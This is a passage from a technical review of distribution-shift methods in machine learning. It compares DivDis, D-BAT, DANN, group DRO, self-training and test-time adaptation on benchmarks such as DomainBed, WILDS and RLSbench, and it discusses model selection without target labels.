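The Camelyon17 results show why the disagreement has to be limited. ERM was right on 80% of the target images. Because there are only two classes, a second model that disagreed with it on every image would be right on only 20%. The second model reached 93.1% accuracy, so if the first model was as accurate as ERM, the two must have disagreed on between 13% and 27% of the images. In this experiment, α was 0.000001.

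### Results for DivDis

Lee and colleagues removed the two smallest groups from the Waterbirds training data, so that the background predicted the bird perfectly. An ensemble of two independently trained ERM models had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to choose between the two models raised it only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. The two ERM models had much the same fault, so the gain came from training the DivDis heads to differ.

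DivDis with four target labels also did better than two methods that used 128 target labels. One added the labelled examples to ERM's training data, and the other refitted the last layer, as in DFR. However, neither of these methods used unlabelled target images.

The results on the original datasets were mixed. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy after tuning for either worst-group or average accuracy.

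| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis depends much less on group labels for tuning, but on CelebA it scored only about eight points above the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues reported for ERM. Lee and colleagues note that the heads won't differ usefully if only one function can fit the source data. This may explain the CelebA result, since a rule based on gender alone would misclassify every woman without blond hair.

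On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled images scored 86.7%, and DANN scored 68.4%. Lee and colleagues took the comparison figures from an earlier benchmark and don't give one for ERM. Unlike the other methods, DivDis also used target labels to choose between heads.

### Which unlabelled data, and how many models?

Neither method can find the shape rule if the unlabelled data contain only red circles and blue squares, because colour and shape never conflict in those images. The unlabelled data don't have to come from the target, though. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on coloured digits from 0 to 4, with randomly coloured digits from 5 to 9 as the unlabelled data, it still scored 90.1%. But for vehicles, replacing the unlabelled cars and trucks with other objects, such as frogs and cats, reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%, only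 eight points above chance. The substitute images must contain the relevant feature in a form the network can transfer to the target.

More models can cover more features, but no one knows in advance how many features predict the label. With two classes, three models can't all disagree on the same input, so wherever D-BAT's first two models disagree, the third has to agree with one of them. DivDis is less limited, because several heads can all be independent of each other. Extra heads also need little extra computation, because they share the rest of the network, while D-BAT trains a new network for each model.

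Lee and colleagues tested this with images made of four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 picture. Each part predicted the label perfectly in the source data. The table shows the accuracy of the best head when only one part determined the correct label.

| Part that determines the label | Two heads | Four heads | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
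| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Going from two heads to four helped on every part, but even with one head per part, the best accuracy on the CIFAR-10 picture was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Using target labels to select a different head would not have solved this, because none of the four had learned much about the picture.

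## Which methods beat ordinary training on realistic shifts?

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats ordinary training, but they use different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning, so several groups have rerun many methods under a common protocol. The best-known of these comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used networks that are small by current standards, so their exact figures are out of date. Their main finding, that a well-tuned ERM network is hard to beat, has mostly held up in 2025 and 2026, with exceptions that depend on the kind of shift.

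### New domains without target data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test of domain generalisation, in which the learner has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target. Its seven image collections include Office-Home, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras at different locations) and two artificial versions of MNIST. Each domain in a collection is the target in turn, with the others as sources.

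They compared ERM with eight other methods. Because no target images are available, DANN matches the source domains with one another. CORAL does the same by matching the means and covariances of the features, and MMD by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy. Group DRO treats each source domain as a group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same last layer is best in every source domain, in the hope that this layer will also suit the target.

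Each method had 20 random choices of settings per target domain. With three repetitions of the whole study, this came to 45,900 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the settings in three ways:

- Source validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out omits each source domain from training in turn and takes the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains.
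- Target validation uses labelled target images, which a real learner would not have.

The table shows average target accuracy over the seven collections.

| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
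| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, and some did much worse than ERM on particular datasets. On DomainNet, the largest, ERM reached 41.2% with source validation, IRM 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%.

The rule for choosing settings changed the ranking. IRM ranked eighth of the nine methods with source validation and second with target validation. Its rise came entirely from Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. With target validation, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 58.5% for ERM, but averaged 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six collections. With source validation, both scored about 52% on Colored MNIST. A network that relies on colour can do well on held-out source images, so source validation can still select it.

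On Terra Incognita, the model-selection rule affected accuracy more than the training method did. Selecting models with target-domain rather than source-domain validation data raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, while the best alternative method beat ERM by only 2.1 points when both used source-domain validation.

### Shifts from real applications

The shift from photographs to cartoons is convenient to study, but few people need a classifier to handle it without any labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets, assembled with specialists, with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, satellite images from later years and molecules with new structures. In the satellite data, one model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa. Koh and colleagues found that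 existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap between source and target performance.

WILDS includes only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. Several other real shifts considered for it did not, including some changes of location in driving images and of reviewer in Yelp reviews. WILDS therefore tests methods but doesn't measure how often a change of data does harm.

The original WILDS had no unlabelled data, so it could not be used to test unsupervised domain adaptation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. They tested DANN, CORAL, SwAV (a form of contrastive pretraining) and self-training, in which a network labels the unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels. FixMatch, a self-training method, predicts the label of a slightly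 altered image and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy, updating the labels in every batch. Noisy Student, another self-training method, trains a teacher network to convergence, uses it to label the unlabelled images, trains a student on them and repeats the cycle.

They tuned every method on labelled data from domains separate from both the training data and the target. Such data is often unavailable to a learner, so the test was fairly generous to the methods. The table shows performance on the target, and the last column is for ERM trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" data.

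| Dataset and measure | ERM | DANN | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV | ERM with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | not available |
| Satellite land use, worst-region accuracy | 34.8% | 34.6% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 58.7% |
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Satellite wealth maps, correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | not available |
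| Molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | not tested | 27.5 | not tested | not available |
| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2% | 53.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 56.4% |

(Macro F1 averages a score for each species that falls if the model misses animals of that species or reports it wrongly.)

DANN did worse than ERM on all six datasets, though some of the differences were within the noise. Only Noisy Student and SwAV clearly beat ERM, and only on two image classification tasks. On land-use classification, Noisy Student gained three points, about an eighth of what true labels would have added.

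For the tissue slides (Camelyon17), Sagawa and colleagues altered the training images at random, partly by changing their colours, which imitates differences in staining between hospitals. This alone raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. ERM's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between training runs, compared with about two for Noisy Student and SwAV. The scores for DANN and Noisy Student match those that Lee and colleagues later compared with DivDis's, but their comparison left out SwAV, which scored 91.4% to DivDis's 90.4%.

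Noisy Student and FixMatch use similar techniques, so the gap of almost 16 points between them on tissue slides is surprising. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that updating the labels in every batch hurts FixMatch, because it starts training on its own predicted labels before they are accurate. Their implementation seems sound, since FixMatch beat ERM on a standard task where the shift is from photographs to sketches.

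The successful methods also depend on knowing how to alter an input without changing its label. This is fairly easy for photographs but much harder for molecules or text, which may explain why no method clearly beat ERM on those datasets.

### When class proportions change

Most adaptation benchmarks keep class frequencies nearly the same in both domains, which hides the problem that Zhao and colleagues identified. For *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) took 56 source-target pairs from 14 collections of images, text and tables, and resampled the target classes at several levels of severity. They trained over 30,000 networks on the resulting 560 pairs, choosing settings and stopping points without target labels.

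They also tested several test-time adaptation methods, which take a trained source network and adjust only a few of its parameters. Two of them, BN-adapt and TENT, change the network's batch-normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. BN-adapt re-estimates the mean and standard deviation on unlabelled target inputs. TENT also adjusts a few weights in these layers to make the network's predictions on target inputs more confident.

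Domain adaptation often helped when the class proportions stayed the same. When they changed most severely, popular methods tended to do worse than source-only training on the image datasets. This was true of both adversarial and non-adversarial methods, with Noisy Student the only exception.

BN-adapt, which normalises features using the target data's mean and standard deviation, can fail when class proportions change. Suppose a feature is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and the network separates them at 0. If the target is 90% dogs, the feature's new mean is 0.8. Subtracting it moves dogs to 0.2 and cats to −1.8, so a little noise is enough to make the network classify a dog as a cat. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it can't change which side of 0 an input is on.

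Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any method. During training, they resample the source to balance its classes and resample the target so that the network's own predictions are balanced. In the example, with correct predictions, this returns the mean to 0. Afterwards, they estimate the real target proportions, multiply each class probability by its estimated proportion and rescale. If the network gives an image a 60% chance of being a cat and the target is 10% cats, the new probability is

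(0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14%.

The corrections often raised accuracy by two to ten points under large changes in proportions, and changed it by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same. With these corrections, BN-adapt and TENT often beat all the other methods under the most extreme changes and required little computation.

No method was best on every kind of data. With the corrections, FixMatch did best overall on images and CDAN on tabular data. On text, source-only training with its final probabilities reweighted did best.

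FixMatch did well on RLSbench but poorly on WILDS, and the choice of images may explain the difference. Nine of the 11 image collections in RLSbench show everyday objects and animals, so these dominate the average, and FixMatch also did well on such images in the WILDS researchers' own check. RLSbench includes tissue slides and satellite images too, but they have little effect on the average.

Results conflict more sharply for the weighted versions of DANN and CDAN. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that weighting improved on DANN in all 100 of their digit tasks. Garg and colleagues also found that weighting improved on plain DANN and CDAN, but the weighted methods often did worse than source-only training under severe changes. One possible reason is that Garg and colleagues used source accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas the earlier work stopped at the best test accuracy.

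### Why published gains shrink

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined 49 papers on adaptation from leading conferences in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021). Of the 35 with official code, 30 chose their models using all the target labels and two more used a subset. Six papers claimed to use a method that needs no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested algorithms from 20 papers under the same conditions. They tried 100 random settings for each algorithm on each task and, at this stage, used target labels to choose among them, as the original papers had done. The table shows accuracy on target images held back from training. MCC trains a network to avoid predictions that are divided between classes.

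| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| MCD | 94.3% | 84.3% | 61.9% |
| MCC | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

The baselines were much stronger than in earlier papers. On Office-Home, Long and colleagues had reported 46.1% for source-only training and 63.8% for CDAN, a gain of 17.7 points. Here CDAN gained 3.4 points, mostly because source-only training already reached 62.6%. DANN also benefited from retuning, since its original result on MNIST-M was only 76.66%. Authors often copy baseline figures from earlier papers, so they compare a carefully tuned new method with an old one that nobody has tuned for years.

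The best algorithms' lead shrank accordingly. On the Office-Home task with the largest lead, papers from 2021 reported an average of 20.3 points over DANN, while Musgrave and colleagues measured 7.9. Inflated claims don't account for all of the reduction, because Musgrave and colleagues trained on 20% fewer images and tested on new ones. They also used the same optimiser for every algorithm, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

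Network size also matters. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS, another DomainBed dataset, used ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the larger ResNet-50. Plain ERM with this network, random image augmentation and careful tuning beat the best published result by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home. They acknowledge that the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

### Choosing a model without target labels

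A learner without target labels needs a validator, a score that stands in for target accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues tested several:

- Information maximisation (IM) is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high if the network is confident about each image and uses many classes.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV) applies importance weighting to the loss on held-out source images.
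- Soft neighbourhood density (SND) is high if each target image has many close neighbours in feature space.

IM can't detect swapped classes. With two equally common classes, a network that is confidently right about every image and one that is confidently wrong about every image both score 0.69, the maximum. SND has a worse flaw, because its score is also high if the network puts all target images in one cluster.

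The table shows the results of using each validator to choose the algorithm, its settings and when to stop training. The last column is the average over the 11 tasks tested. Only networks with at least 98% of the source-only network's accuracy on source data were eligible.

| Basis for the choice | MNIST → MNIST-M | Amazon → webcam | Average of 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 95.2% | 94.7% | 82.6% |
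| IM | 54.1% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DEV | 67.0% | 79.1% | 67.5% |
| SND | 10.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 77.4% | 71.5% |

Choosing with IM or DEV gave a lower average than not adapting at all, though the comparison is slightly inexact because the last row is for held-out target images and the others are for images used in training. SND picked networks with the accuracy of random guessing. The 98% threshold came from looking at the networks with the best target accuracy, so a real learner would have had to guess it.

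The validators did better when the algorithm was already fixed. Selecting with DEV instead of target labels then lowered MCC's average by 3.3 points and DANN's by 5.5. With target labels, DANN's average over the 11 tasks was about one point higher than MCC's, so selecting with DEV would probably put MCC ahead. Results varied widely between tasks, which makes it hard to rely on any validator for a new one.

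*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) extended the comparison to a million saved networks from ten algorithms. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) added that popular training losses, such as prediction entropy, can also serve as validators. That seems risky if the algorithm has already minimised the same loss, because a low value may show only that training worked as intended.

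Rosenfeld and Garg's DIS² bound could also rank networks without target labels, but it would favour DANN over ERM because adversarial training lowers the bound.

### Recent comparisons

Researchers still often tune on target data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats ERM on all the real datasets in DomainBed, but the method was tuned on validation data from the target distribution. The comparison is fair if ERM was tuned the same way. It doesn't show that the method would still win with validation data from the source distributions, and IRM's results are a reason to doubt that it would.

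A larger test avoids this problem. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on inputs that combine different types of data, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods and chose settings on held-out source data. The tasks were to recognise actions in new kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens) or by new kinds of actor (HAC, with humans, animals and cartoons), diagnose motor faults under new operating conditions, and judge speakers' sentiment in a new dataset.

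JAT trains features adversarially with gradient reversal, as DANN does. MOOSA adds training objectives such as predicting one kind of input from another. MBCD trains the network to agree with a running average of its own past versions. The table shows average target accuracy, using the video-and-sound version of the two action tasks.

| Task | ERM | JAT | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target labels |
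|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, EPIC-Kitchens | 59.78% | 62.98% | 63.76% | 64.87% | 71.05% |
| Actions, HAC | 68.93% | 69.75% | 70.95% | 70.17% | 92.81% |
| Motor faults | 69.90% | 70.88% | 78.23% | 69.14% | 99.87% |
| Sentiment | 65.63% | 66.14% | 66.60% | 62.34% | 75.22% |

MOOSA beat ERM on all ten averages (four combinations of inputs for each action dataset and one for each other task), by between one and eight points. JAT and a third method, CMRF, also beat ERM on all ten, so Dong and colleagues are too harsh in describing the gains over ERM as marginal. JAT's gains were smaller than MOOSA's, at half a point to four points, but better than DANN's results on DomainBed. JAT's gains don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because JAT applies it to each kind of input separately as well as to the combined features.

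Their other conclusions are well supported. MBCD was the best method on the kitchen task and the worst on motor faults, so a method's rank on one task is weak evidence of its rank on another. On HAC and motor faults, even MOOSA remained more than 20 points below a network trained on target labels. All the methods also lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers corrupted or removed an input.

### Misleading clues

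Group DRO did badly on DomainBed but well on Waterbirds and CelebA. It still beat ERM in the 2026 experiments of Kim and colleagues, where three groups form the source and the fourth is the target. Without any target images, it reached 61.4% on Waterbirds and 63.0% on CelebA, compared with 48.4% and 35.5% for ERM.

The difference probably lies in the source data. In Kim and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, the source has landbirds on water but no waterbirds on land. The images of landbirds on water are exceptions to the rule that water means waterbird, so giving them more weight makes the network rely less on the background. In most DomainBed collections, a change of domain alters how the images look but not which clues predict the label, so giving more weight to the hardest source domain doesn't have this benefit.

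Existing adaptation methods did badly on the same task, although all used target images and ten target labels per class for tuning. On CelebA, all nine scored below ERM, at 23.5% to 31.8%. On Waterbirds, four of the nine beat ERM, and the best, MCD, reached 59.0%. Every target image has the same label, the most extreme change in class proportions possible, so matching the domains would do harm even without a misleading background, as it did in RLSbench.

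### Have large pretrained models reduced the problem?

Pretraining on broad data has nearly solved some of the older benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested classifiers on features from CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, large image models pretrained on very varied pictures. Its method also gives the classifier each image's domain, for example as a text description such as "a pencil sketch". Five of the pretrained models averaged between 89.0% and 98.6% accuracy on PACS, compared with 85.7% for ERM with a ResNet-50 in DomainBed.

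The method usually beat a classifier trained on the pooled domains without this information, but for the largest models the improvement was marginal or had levelled off. Most of the progress on PACS therefore seems to come from the pretrained features. It is less clear that these models generalise to new domains, because pictures from the web include many sketches and cartoons, so the target domain may no longer be new to them.

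Most of the networks tested on the specialised data in the extended WILDS started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on large amounts of text, yet they still performed much worse on target data than on source data. Sagawa and colleagues also continued pretraining their text models on the unlabelled comments and reviews. This didn't help, perhaps because the original pretraining data already resembled this text, as they suggest. SwAV's success on tissue slides fits this explanation, since ordinary photographs look very different from tissue under a microscope.

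More recent results from medicine are similar. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned anatomix, a pretrained model for biomedical images, either in full or only in its decoder. On every dataset tested, both versions did significantly worse on shifted data than the paper's own method, which keeps the pretrained features fixed. Fine-tuning with ERM optimises only the source loss, so it can discard features that would have transferred. Sharma and Tapadiva tested 15 pretrained networks on blood cells and found nearly perfect source scores but very different target scores.

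Adaptation and DRO can still improve a pretrained model, though the gains vary. Wu and Choudhury's adversarial training gained four points on translated text but helped less on long essays, and Awasthi and colleagues needed target labels to improve on fine-tuning by one to three points. Xu and colleagues reported substantial gains from robust preference tuning. These experiments cover different tasks, and the methods' inventors ran most of them. No one has yet compared the methods in a common test on large pretrained models, as DomainBed did with ResNet-50.
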